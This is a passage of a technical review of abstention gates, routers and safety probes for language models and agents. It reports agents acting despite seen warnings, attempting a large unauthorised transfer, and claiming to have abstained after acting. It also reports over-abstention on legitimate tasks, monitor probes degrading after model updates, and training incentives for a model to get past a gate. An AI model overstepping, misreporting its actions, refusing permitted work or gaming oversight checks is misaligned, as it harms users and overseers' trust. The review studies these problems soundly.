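Lugoloobi and colleagues built such a router from probes that read the prompt before any model answers. The router chose between two models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium or high reasoning effort. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, it matched that model's 93.3% at a reported saving of 37%, although the stated costs of $1.15 and $1.75 imply 34%. On GSM8K's school problems it chose the smaller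 mathematics model, which was right 94.5% of the time for $0.34, compared with 94.4% for $2.40 at high effort. These savings are points on curves traced by varying λ, so an operator who has to choose λ in advance may save less.

The probes in that router use the hidden states of the same models whose success they predict. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) instead used the hidden states of open models to predict the success of other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose hidden states are not public. A gate can therefore use one model's hidden states to decide whether another should answer. For a pool of nine models, the method's average AUROC on familiar kinds of question was 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the best router that used only a numerical summary of the text.

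They then tested the router on two distribution shifts. For the nearer shift, they trained it on science and mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and tested it on 3,503 questions in the humanities and social sciences. The models it chose were right 88.15% of the time, 0.74 percentage points less than with a router trained on the full range of questions. The paper's text describes this as the smallest loss of any router, but its table lists two text-based routers that lost only 0.40 and 0.43 points, though both started from lower accuracies.

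For the far shift, Varshney and colleagues excluded Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, from the training data and tested on 1,225 of its questions. Accuracy fell from 44.33% to 32.90%. The average AUROC was 0.637, which is a ranking failure. The best text-based competitor scored lower, at 0.554, but one text-based router reached the same accuracy.

The small loss on the near shift is weaker evidence for gates than for routers. All nine models were right on 52.5% of the questions in the full pool, and a poor choice between models does no harm on those questions. A router also avoids the simplest threshold failure. If a shift adds the same amount to every model's predicted success, the router makes the same choice because the differences between models don't change, but a gate with a fixed threshold admits more queries.

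### Choosing the comparison after the test

How well a router appears to perform also depends on the baseline, which is usually the best single model in the pool. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) points out that a major benchmark picks this model using the test results, which no operator has in advance. Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect on HELM Safety, using 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. The router and one version of the baseline learned from some categories and were tested on others. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful response. For the three smaller pool sizes, the figures are averages over many pools.

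| Models in the pool | Best single model, chosen on test data | Best single model, chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

At every pool size, the router loses to the first competitor and beats the second. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that training and test data resembled each other, choosing the competitor on test data gave it an advantage of only 0.3 to 3.0 points. With whole categories held out, the advantage was 4.5 to 11.3 points, so an evaluation on data similar to the training data would miss most of the bias.

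Routing also appears to add little in the fair comparison. In 82% to 91% of the combinations of pool and test category, the router sent every request to the single model that an operator would have chosen from the training data. The median difference between the router and that model was zero. These results concern harmful responses, but hindsight can distort an evaluation of correctness in the same way. A gate whose threshold is set using labels from the new domain has an advantage that it would not have when first deployed there.

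### The same questions with a new model

Even if users keep asking the same questions, the operator may replace or fine-tune the model behind the gate. A probe then receives hidden states from a model it was not trained on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze linear probes trained on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them after 12 kinds of update. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. The study ran 2,520 tests across layers and training runs.

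| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share with a drop of at least 0.05 | Share with AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits and is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model, did the most damage, even though quantization alone did very little. The damage also depended on the subject of the probe. AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of the personal-information probes, but in only 8% of tests of the probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle personal information, which may explain part of this difference.

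The updates had mostly moved the information in the hidden states without destroying it. In 42 tests, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair without labels, which runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and fits a linear map from the new hidden states to the old ones so that the frozen probe still works. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the criterion was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70 was enough.

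A stable AUROC after a model update does not show that the threshold still works. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probes or thresholds. They ran 18 tests on public models with up to 9 billion parameters. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. In the other nine, most of which updated a model that was already instruction-tuned, the rate at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

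In the worst case, an update of Mistral-7B raised false alarms from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. No other test had a larger change in AUROC. False alarms fell sharply only once, after a later Mistral update. This was more dangerous than the rise because the share of harmful prompts the probe flagged also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%, although AUROC moved only from 0.978 to 0.973.

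A threshold set for rare events is very sensitive to shifts in the scores. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If all the scores then rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. Shire and Kim found that real updates also change the spread of the scores. A model that only shifted and stretched the old scores, keeping their order, predicted the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved.

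The two studies differ in how much updates damaged the ranking itself. LoRA fine-tuning lowered AUROC by a median of about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's experiments and 0.037 in Duan's. Their models, data and probes all differed, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the gap. Neither study tested a gate for answerability or expected correctness, but both failures come from changes in the hidden states, so there is no obvious reason those gates would avoid them.

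### Longer reasoning before the answer

The model's settings can also change how much a gate can predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for GPT-OSS-20B at each level of reasoning effort, so no probe was out of date. Each probe predicted whether the most frequent of five sampled answers would be right, and they averaged the results over three sets of mathematics problems.

| Reasoning effort | Model's accuracy | Linear probe, AUROC | Nonlinear probe, AUROC | Word frequencies, AUROC |
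|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones, plausibly because more of the outcome depended on reasoning that came after the prompt. Moving the threshold would not improve the probe's predictions.

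Lugoloobi and colleagues also emphasise that the model writes more on problems that people find hard, even when it can solve them reliably, and that this tendency grows with reasoning effort. A long chain of reasoning is therefore a poor predictor of failure. The probe predicted failures better than human difficulty ratings did at every level of effort.

The usual explanation for the falling AUROC, that the information is still there in a less accessible form, has mixed support. At high effort, a small neural network reached 0.76 on the same hidden states, close to its score at low effort, but this recovery did not extend to other tests. On another set of competition problems, the correlation between predicted and true success rates fell from 0.44 at low effort to 0.11 at high effort for the network, and from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear probe. On programming problems, the network did worse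 than the linear probe at every effort level.

The 0.76 may also be partly luck. AIME 2025, one of the three sets in the average, has only 30 problems. At 93.3% accuracy, the model misses two of them, so the AUROC for that set depends heavily on how those two problems are ranked. The same applies to the linear probe's 0.64. But the whole fall is unlikely to be noise, given the decline at medium effort and the lower correlations on the other competition problems. On programming problems, the linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, but the model's success rate hardly changed there either.

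An operator should also compare the gate's benefit with that of extra reasoning. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gate with an AUROC of 0.78 that refuses 20% of problems at low effort lowers the error rate from 13.4% to 8.0%. High effort without a gate also has an error rate of 8.0%, with no refusals. Adding a gate that refuses 20% at high effort would lower it to 6.5% with the linear probe or 4.8% with the nonlinear one. When a model can reason for longer, a gate that decides beforehand therefore has fewer errors to prevent and may be worse at finding them. It still avoids spending computation on problems the model cannot solve.

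### The price of each repair

Resetting the threshold is the repair that takes the least work. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In all nine tests in the first group, this returned the false-alarm rate on other prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels. It did not always restore detection. In the Mistral test with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

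An operator can also use the stored prompts to decide whether a reset is necessary. A check based on the average and spread of the prompts' scores flagged 92% of the cases in which false alarms had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which false alarms had changed that much.

Mapping the new hidden states back to the old ones needs no labels either, but the operator must keep the old model or its stored hidden states. The mapping can repair the ranking and still leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tried two versions of the map on three groups of nine updates. The false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 with the other. An operator who uses this repair should therefore measure the false-alarm rate again.

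For an answerability gate, the operator can reuse a stored set of labelled questions with each new model release, because the labels do not depend on the model. The operator can run the questions through the new model, reset the threshold and, if the ranking has worsened, refit the probe on the same labels. A gate for expected correctness takes more work to maintain, because the new model must answer the stored questions again and someone must grade the answers before the operator can refit the gate or certify its threshold. Changing the reasoning effort requires the same work, and a router requires it for every model that changes.

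Either gate needs new labels for new kinds of question, unless the operator learns the threshold from feedback on live answers and accepts errors in the meantime. Saeed and colleagues adapted their models to three new domains, using 300 labelled examples from each for training and another 160 to certify a threshold. On the requests that often fitted none of the specific options, the smaller model then answered 44.5% with an error rate of 4.5%, and the larger one answered 67.0% with an error rate of 3.5%. Both models still refused all the bank requests. On financial news, the smaller model answered about 5 of 400 test questions and got 2 wrong, while the larger one answered about 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong. Both error rates exceeded the 10% target, even with newly certified thresholds.

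## Experiments with agents that act over many steps

An agent that uses tools may find the answer to a question that looked unanswerable, or may open a file that contradicts a routine-looking request. Liu and colleagues' benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task that the agent should carry out and a version that it should leave undone because of one change to the request, the tools or the data. The changes fall into eight scenarios. The last column of the table shows how often an agent handled both tasks in a pair correctly, averaged over 17 models available by May 2026.

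| Scenario | Example | What changes | Pairs | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named | Request | 39 | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" | Request | 30 | 39% |
| Contradictory demands | Travel to Paris on a flight that departs from Paris | Request | 32 | 33% |
| High stakes | Post my salary details to the company channel | Request | 31 | 36% |
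| Missing tool | Send a Slack message using only email tools | Tool list | 34 | 67% |
| Broken tool | The only tool for one step always returns an error | Tool behaviour | 34 | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | Data | 30 | 28% |
| Emerging danger | Files in a temporary folder carry a "do not delete" tag | Data | 33 | 55% |

### What a gate on the first request could catch

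In the first four scenarios, the two requests in a pair differ, so a perfect gate could tell them apart by reading the request alone. These scenarios account for 132 pairs, or 50%. If the gate also reads the tool list, the share rises to 63%. In the other 97 pairs, the gate receives identical input for both tasks, so it blocks both or neither and can't get any of these pairs right, however good its probe is. Blocking at random would get at most a quarter of them right.

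A gate can still help a lot if the agent handles the remaining scenarios itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best agent in the main test, got 59.5% of pairs right. Judging from its success rate on the tasks it should carry out, a perfect gate for the first five scenarios would raise this score to about 79%. A perfect monitor covering only the last three scenarios would raise it from 59.5% to about 72%. The agents have more trouble with some warnings in the request than with broken tools or dangers that emerge later.

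Real gates are far from perfect, and the agents already screen out some tasks themselves. Liu and colleagues measured how well each agent separated the tasks it should carry out from those it should not, independently of how readily it acted. If the underlying scores are normally distributed, the agents' results correspond to AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.93. Wagner's probes reached only about 0.7 on forum questions with false premises. A gate with that AUROC would separate tasks less well than any of the agents, but it could still help if it made different mistakes.

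### How the agents failed to stop

On average, the agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those they should leave undone. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only agent that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for abstaining. The agents were no better at abstaining when a task would change something (58.5%) than when it was only a request for information (61.8%).

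For the last three scenarios, Liu and colleagues located the point in each run where the reason to stop first appeared in a tool result. They used a language model to find it when the reason lay in the data. Of 1,637 runs in which the agent should have stopped:

- 62.6% ended with a correct abstention.
- In 27.6%, the agent saw the reason to stop and went ahead anyway.
- In 8.6%, it never came across the reason.
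- In 1.2%, it acted before the reason was visible.

In 74% of the failures, the agent had already seen the evidence. A monitor that reads tool results would have had the evidence it needed in those cases, but a gate on the first request would not. In another 23%, the agent never looked in the right place, and a monitor could prevent those failures only by prompting the agent to look there.

Individual runs show how an agent can see a problem and still proceed. One user asked for a cancellation only if a traveller check succeeded, but the checking tool returned an error. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 tried it five times and then cancelled. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool, but looked up the user's account, treated that as verification and cancelled. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account. The transfers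 failed only because the account held $4,825.33, so an evaluation based only on the final balance would have counted these agents as safe.

A check of only the agent's final message would also give the wrong result for some failures. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent acted and then claimed to have abstained. In another 17.8%, it took no harmful action but never told the user there was a problem.

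An operator can change how often an agent abstains rather than acts by editing the system prompt, without adding a gate. Liu and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark on three models with one of two instructions added to the system prompt. The mild instruction was one sentence allowing the agent to ask or decline. The strong one was a list of checks written with knowledge of the eight scenarios. The table shows the share of pairs handled correctly.

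| Model | No instruction | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 55.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% |

The instructions helped the two models that had acted too readily and harmed the one that was already cautious. Under the strong instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 19%.

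No agent passed 60% in the main test, but Gemini 3 Flash did with the strong instruction, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 64.1% when a different software framework ran its tools. Each model attempted each task only once in the main test, so differences of a few points mean little. The simulated tools are simpler than real ones because nothing changes during a task unless the agent changes it. With real tools, another customer might take the last seat while the agent is checking the price.

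### Stopping late

An agent that eventually stops may have spent many turns on an impossible task. Luo, Wen and Wang distinguish three outcomes in *Agentic Abstention*. In timely abstention, the agent stops as soon as it has evidence that the task is impossible. In delayed abstention, it makes unnecessary tool calls before stopping, and in failed abstention, it doesn't stop within its turn limit. They tested 13 systems on more than 28,000 tasks, which included shopping on a simulated website, working in a computer terminal and answering questions with a search tool.

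Agents often abstained too late. In the web shop, the strongest baseline abstained in time on 26.7% of the tasks that called for it, but eventually abstained on 83.2%. In the terminal, the highest rate of timely abstention among the tested configurations of GPT-5.4-mini was 21.6%. Larger models were more likely to abstain eventually, but improved less at abstaining in time. Many of the delays came from tasks with a missing product or prerequisite, because the agent had to look for it before it could find out that it was missing.

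Luo and colleagues then tried to teach agents when to stop without changing their weights. Their method, CONVOLVE, analyses 20 complete runs, extracts lessons about when the evidence justified stopping and adds them to the agent's prompt as a short list of rules. Timely abstention in the web shop rose from 26.7% to 57.4%, and eventual abstention from 83.2% to 100%. Lessons from smaller models also helped larger ones. These rates count only tasks that the agent should abandon, so an agent that stopped too readily would also score well. This is a concern because wrongful abstention also increased with the number of turns in the web shop and the terminal.

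### What searching changes

A search tool changes both quantities that a gate might predict. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without access to Wikipedia. It used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for length and topic. For example, the unanswerable "How many eggs do tigers lay?" was paired with the answerable "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" The models could search up to ten times per question.

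With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. A gate trained to predict each model's correctness without search would therefore be out of date for at least 13% of these questions, and would tend to refuse questions that the model can now answer.

Average abstention on the unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of this fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped by more than 30 points to 27.5%. For the other eight models, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search therefore did more good than harm to most of the models' answers, but on average it doubled the cost per correct response. Xie and colleagues calculate this cost from the tokens a model reads and writes, plus a charge for each search.

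When the search limit for one model, o4-mini, was raised from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions gained most from the first search and levelled off after about seven, while abstention on unanswerable questions kept getting worse. Models abstained more often when the retrieved text directly indicated that the question had no answer. A search can therefore supply evidence for abstaining when a question rests on a false premise, and a gate that blocks the query first would save the cost of the search but lose that evidence. No search can reveal who will win the 2030 World Cup, so refusing that question early saves money without losing useful evidence.

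### Evidence that makes agents answer the unknowable

Tool results can also lead an agent to answer an unanswerable question. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a stock would close higher ten trading days later. Each model could give a probability, search the web for information available up to the day of the question, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. All 40 cases postdated the models' training, and the price rose in half of them. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment and varied the data shown with the question.

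| Data shown | Models that committed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count as commitments, the full panel's commitment rate falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the additional answers were therefore hedged, and a client who hears "53%" has not been badly misled. The forecasts were still slightly less accurate than always saying 50%, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

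The models could identify unpredictable questions when instructed to classify them before acting. With the full panel, they called the question inherently unpredictable 90% of the time. Across the bare question and the full panel, they committed in only 0.4% of the cases where they had called it unpredictable. The instruction reduced commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. The models could also interpret the data. In a further experiment with cryptocurrency, sports and weather, each model answered at least 98.6% of the questions that the panel did settle, such as whether an indicator was above a given value, and the answers were nearly always correct.

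Another experiment, on 24 events, tested whether the numbers on the panel had to be true to raise commitment. Commitment was 24.5% with a thin panel that contained prices and two indicators, and 37.6% with the full genuine panel. It was 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced six indicators with values from an earlier date, and 36.8% when every number came from another date. The 90% interval for the difference between 36.8% and the genuine panel's 37.6% runs from −4.5 to +2.7 percentage points.

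This result shows that the models weren't responding to real information about the future price. It doesn't show that they ignore false data, because the substituted numbers were consistent with each other and the models had no way to detect the change. Three of the 12 models, all Claude models, accounted for nearly all of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed on 4.2% of thin panels, 62.5% of full ones and 70.8% of those with fabricated indicators. Four models never committed in these three conditions, and three nearly always did. One of the four gave unreadable output in three quarters of its responses, which counted as not committing.

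Aggarwal acknowledges other weaknesses. The 5-point margin for calling the panels equivalent was set after the first estimate was known. The weather panels included a real forecast of the chance of rain, so a model that repeated it may have been behaving sensibly. Only the stock and cryptocurrency questions had known outcomes to check the forecasts against.

The results suggest that a gate's input matters. Models rarely committed when given only the question, so a gate that runs before any market data arrives would avoid the effect of the panel. But without the panel, the gate couldn't determine whether the data settles the question. If the operator adds retrieved data to the prompt before the gate runs, the panel might influence the gate too, but this study doesn't test that.

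### A small model trained to decline

Aggarwal also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to decline unpredictable questions. The training set had 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases came with a panel of irrelevant data. Each of these had a counterpart whose panel contained the answer, so the model couldn't learn to decline whenever it saw a panel. The training examples included written reasoning before each decision.

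The trained model never committed to an answer on the original 40 stock questions, whatever data it saw. With 40 questions per condition, the 95% interval for each commitment rate still extends to 8.8%. The model answered all the matched questions that could be answered from the data. When it saw two prices, however, it asked for a pointless web search on 27 of the 40 stock questions instead of properly refusing.

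Aggarwal tested whether the model was simply declining every question about the future, which would have produced much the same result. Aggarwal wrote 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and 54 questions about hidden facts in the present, such as the result of a die already rolled and covered. The model declined all the questions about hidden facts and none about the future, so it had learned more than a rule about tense. It may still have relied on words such as "fair" or "covered", which were common in the training cases.

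The trained behaviour broke down when the model had to give only a decision and a probability. Aggarwal measured this by subtracting the percentage of answerable questions the model declined from the percentage of unknowable questions it declined. A score of 100 means the model separated the two kinds of question perfectly, and 0 means it didn't separate them at all.

| Questions | Prompt with room for reasoning | Decision and probability only |
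|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 100 | 54 |
| Sports | 100 | 4 |
| Weather | 83 | −8 |

The model wrote out its reasoning in all 288 responses to the first prompt and none of the 288 to the second. Across 11 trained versions, accuracy on questions the model should have answered also fell, from 89% to 99% with room for reasoning to between 46% and 78% without it.

Most versions replaced refusals with useless searches, which is less harmful than making a forecast. But one version, trained on a slightly smaller set of 516 cases, committed on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions when the prompt showed the most data, and each time gave a probability, on average 18.5 percentage points from 50%. Three of the four versions trained on the smaller set committed on at least some questions under this prompt. The seven trained on the full set seldom committed, and never gave a probability when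 they did.

Aggarwal notes that the sets of questions differ, so the whole failure can't be attributed to the format. The experiments used one small model, with 24 to 40 cases per condition, and the test on the original stock questions used only one training run and its continuation. This kind of training builds abstention into the model that answers, so an operator who changes the output format may unknowingly disable it. A separate probe that reads the prompt may avoid this failure because it doesn't need the model to write anything, but the new wording could still shift its scores.

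### Deriving a rule for every step

If later evidence is so useful, a system could decide repeatedly whether to continue. Davidov and colleagues derive a rule for doing this while a model is reasoning. Let a correct final answer be worth 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the model has read the query x and written t tokens, y₁ to y_t. If it carries on to the end, the value of its position is the chance that it will be right:

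V_t = P(final answer correct | x, y₁, …, y_t).

Now suppose the system abstains with probability q at this point, and that carrying on is worth C. The expected value is

q · r + (1 − q) · C.

This is a straight line in q, so the best choice is at one end: abstain for certain if C is less than r, and otherwise continue. The difficulty is that C depends on when the system will abstain later, which is what the rule is supposed to decide. Davidov and colleagues avoid this circularity by using the value for a model that never abstains. Their rule is to stop as soon as

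V_t < r.

Before the first token, V₀ is the expected correctness p(x). If the penalty for abstaining is c, as in Chow's rule, then r = 1 − c and the condition becomes p(x) < 1 − c. The first step of the rule is therefore an ordinary pre-response gate with Chow's threshold.

With exact values, checking at every step can't do worse than this gate. Both refuse the same queries at the start, but the stepwise rule also stops runs whose value later falls below r. In the earlier example with 1,000 queries, a post-answer check reduced the total loss from 160 to 125 by withholding 100 answers that had a 0.35 chance of being right. If the model's reasoning reveals those cases partway through, the stepwise rule gives the same reduction without finishing those answers.

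Davidov and colleagues estimate V_t with the small neural network described earlier. To train it, they labelled every point in a completed solution according to whether the final answer was right. The table shows each method's accuracy on the 10% of competition problems it answered after abstaining on the other 90%.

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Best gate on the prompt | Check at every token |
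|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 91% |

Abstaining on 90% of problems is extreme, but the stepwise rule was also ahead at every other abstention rate tested. It saved fewer tokens than a gate on the prompt, though. When both methods abstained on 10% of problems, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as the gate. When both abstained on 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many.

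The rule is not always the best one for a given model. Suppose a query has a 0.6 chance of success, but the first few lines of reasoning will show whether that chance is 1.0 or 0.2, with equal probability. With r = 0.7, the rule refuses at once and earns 0.7. Carrying on and stopping only if the chance turns out to be 0.2 would earn 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, assuming no penalty for generating tokens. Davidov and colleagues recognise this "option value of waiting", and their guarantee against a later fixed check requires either that the rule never stops before that check or that poor runs do not recover before it. They prove that the rule is optimal only if the underlying model is already as good as possible.

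### Where an agent should pause

The value of waiting matters more for agents because looking something up is usually harmless. Suppose the traveller wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat, and a seat is free with probability 0.6. Success is worth 1, refusing is worth 0.7, and cancelling without a replacement is worth 0. A gate on the request should refuse, since going straight ahead has an expected value of only 0.6. An agent that checks for seats first, then cancels if it finds one and refuses otherwise, has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

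After the cancellation, the agent can no longer abstain and leave the traveller where they started. The value of abstaining therefore changes during the task, but the rule above treats that value, r, as fixed. Davidov and colleagues suggest a varying r as future work. For an agent, this is a reason to allow quick searches first and require a high chance of success before any call that changes something.

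Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a checkpoint that is close to this idea. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the checkpoint blocks a tool call when the request is underspecified, the agent hasn't verified something it relies on, or the agent lacks the authority to act. The system then asks the user, carries out a limited check or hands the task to someone else.

Each additional check is another chance to stop a sound task. If a check wrongly stops 5% of sound steps and its errors are independent, checking every tool call would stop 14% of sound tasks with three calls, the median in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and 60% of those with 18, the maximum. Tasks that change something contain only about 1.2 calls that make changes on average, so checking only those calls would wrongly stop about 6% of sound tasks of this kind.

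However, checking only those calls can miss a reason to stop. Of the 97 pairs in which that reason appears during the task, 47 ask the agent to change something and 50 only ask for a report. An agent writing a report may never make a call that triggers the checkpoint, and its last search may be the one that reveals the conflict. For those tasks, the system also needs to check the report against the tool results before the user sees it.

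## Whether training gives models a reason to get past a gate

The gates and checks described so far work with a model whose weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the weights to earn a higher score, so the scoring rule affects how often a model guesses and may also affect how well a gate in front of the model works.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts k points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt is worth p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when

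p > k / (1 + k).

The result is Chow's rule on a different scale, with an abstention penalty of c = 1/(1 + k). Answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of success is above 50% if k is 1, above 75% if k is 3 and above 90% if k is 9. If k is 0, answering scores better whenever there is any chance of being right. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random then scores 1/365 of a point on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

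Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why invented answers survive training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use binary grading, which treats an abstention like an error. On such a benchmark, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, so developers who aim for high scores end up favouring guessing. The proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.)

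The argument shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from benchmarks. Some errors start earlier, when a model first learns to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Binary grading would explain why later training doesn't remove these errors.

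### What reasoning training does to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have, and the drop extended to mathematics and science. When a problem omitted a necessary quantity, they often invented it. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens helped it solve more problems, but its abstention did not improve on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and got worse on another. The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning but left them out of the final answer.

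Both models learned from written examples of reasoning, so a reward could have affected them only indirectly. Tülu 3 allows a more direct comparison because its models were saved after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved as the model learned from example responses and then from preferences between responses, except on questions with missing context. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward caused the decline. This is plausible, but the last stage also used different training questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect.

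These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on part of the same benchmark in *TIAR*. All three still answered about a third of the mathematics problems that lacked necessary information, but none abstained on a complete problem. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 53 incomplete problems, so the differences between the three models mean little.

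### How often current models guess

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses on questions it fails to answer correctly. On the firm's leaderboard in autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate.

The firm's main index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves refusals unpenalised. A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, so k = 1. On the same autumn leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had 46 points but the highest accuracy, at 68%. These figures imply that Fable was wrong on about 22% of the questions and abstained on about 10%, so it guessed on roughly 70% of the questions it did not get right. Carbon was not among the top three for accuracy, where third place was 66%, so its guess rate was at most about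 35%. Fable therefore ranks above Carbon under binary grading but below it when each wrong answer is penalised by a full point.

A low guess rate does not show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on a slightly earlier leaderboard. The index is more informative because it also counts correct answers. Scores on it have risen quickly since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, when even the best models scored only slightly above 0. None of these figures shows why the models differ, and a model may guess often for reasons other than the reward it received in training.

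### What passing the gate is worth

Suppose a developer puts a gate in front of a model during training. Refused tasks and errors score 0, and correct answers score 1. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected score of 0.2 if the gate lets it through and 0 if it doesn't, so training rewards whatever gets the task through. If errors score −1 instead, the expected score for the same task is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 when the gate lets it through, and the incentive disappears.

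In the earlier example with 1,000 queries, the gate admits the groups with success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75 and refuses the 200 queries with a success probability of 0.2. Letting every query through raises the expected score from 700 to 740 if failures carry no penalty, but lowers it from 600 to 480 if each failure loses 1 point. These figures are inferred from the scoring rule, not measured in an experiment.

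The penalty for errors also has to match the gate's threshold. Suppose the gate requires a 90% chance of success, but success earns 1 point and an error loses only 1. A task with a 70% chance of success then has an expected score of 0.4 points if it gets past the gate. The penalty must be at least 9 points to remove the incentive to get past the gate on every task it refuses.

A model's incentive to get past an answerability gate comes mainly from the answerable questions that the gate wrongly refuses. Each of these is worth p, whereas the model gains nothing when an unanswerable question passes, provided that the grader doesn't give credit for invented answers. Wagner's gate for forum questions would refuse 562 of the 750 sound questions in a typical thousand. If the model could answer half of those, it would lose 281 points.

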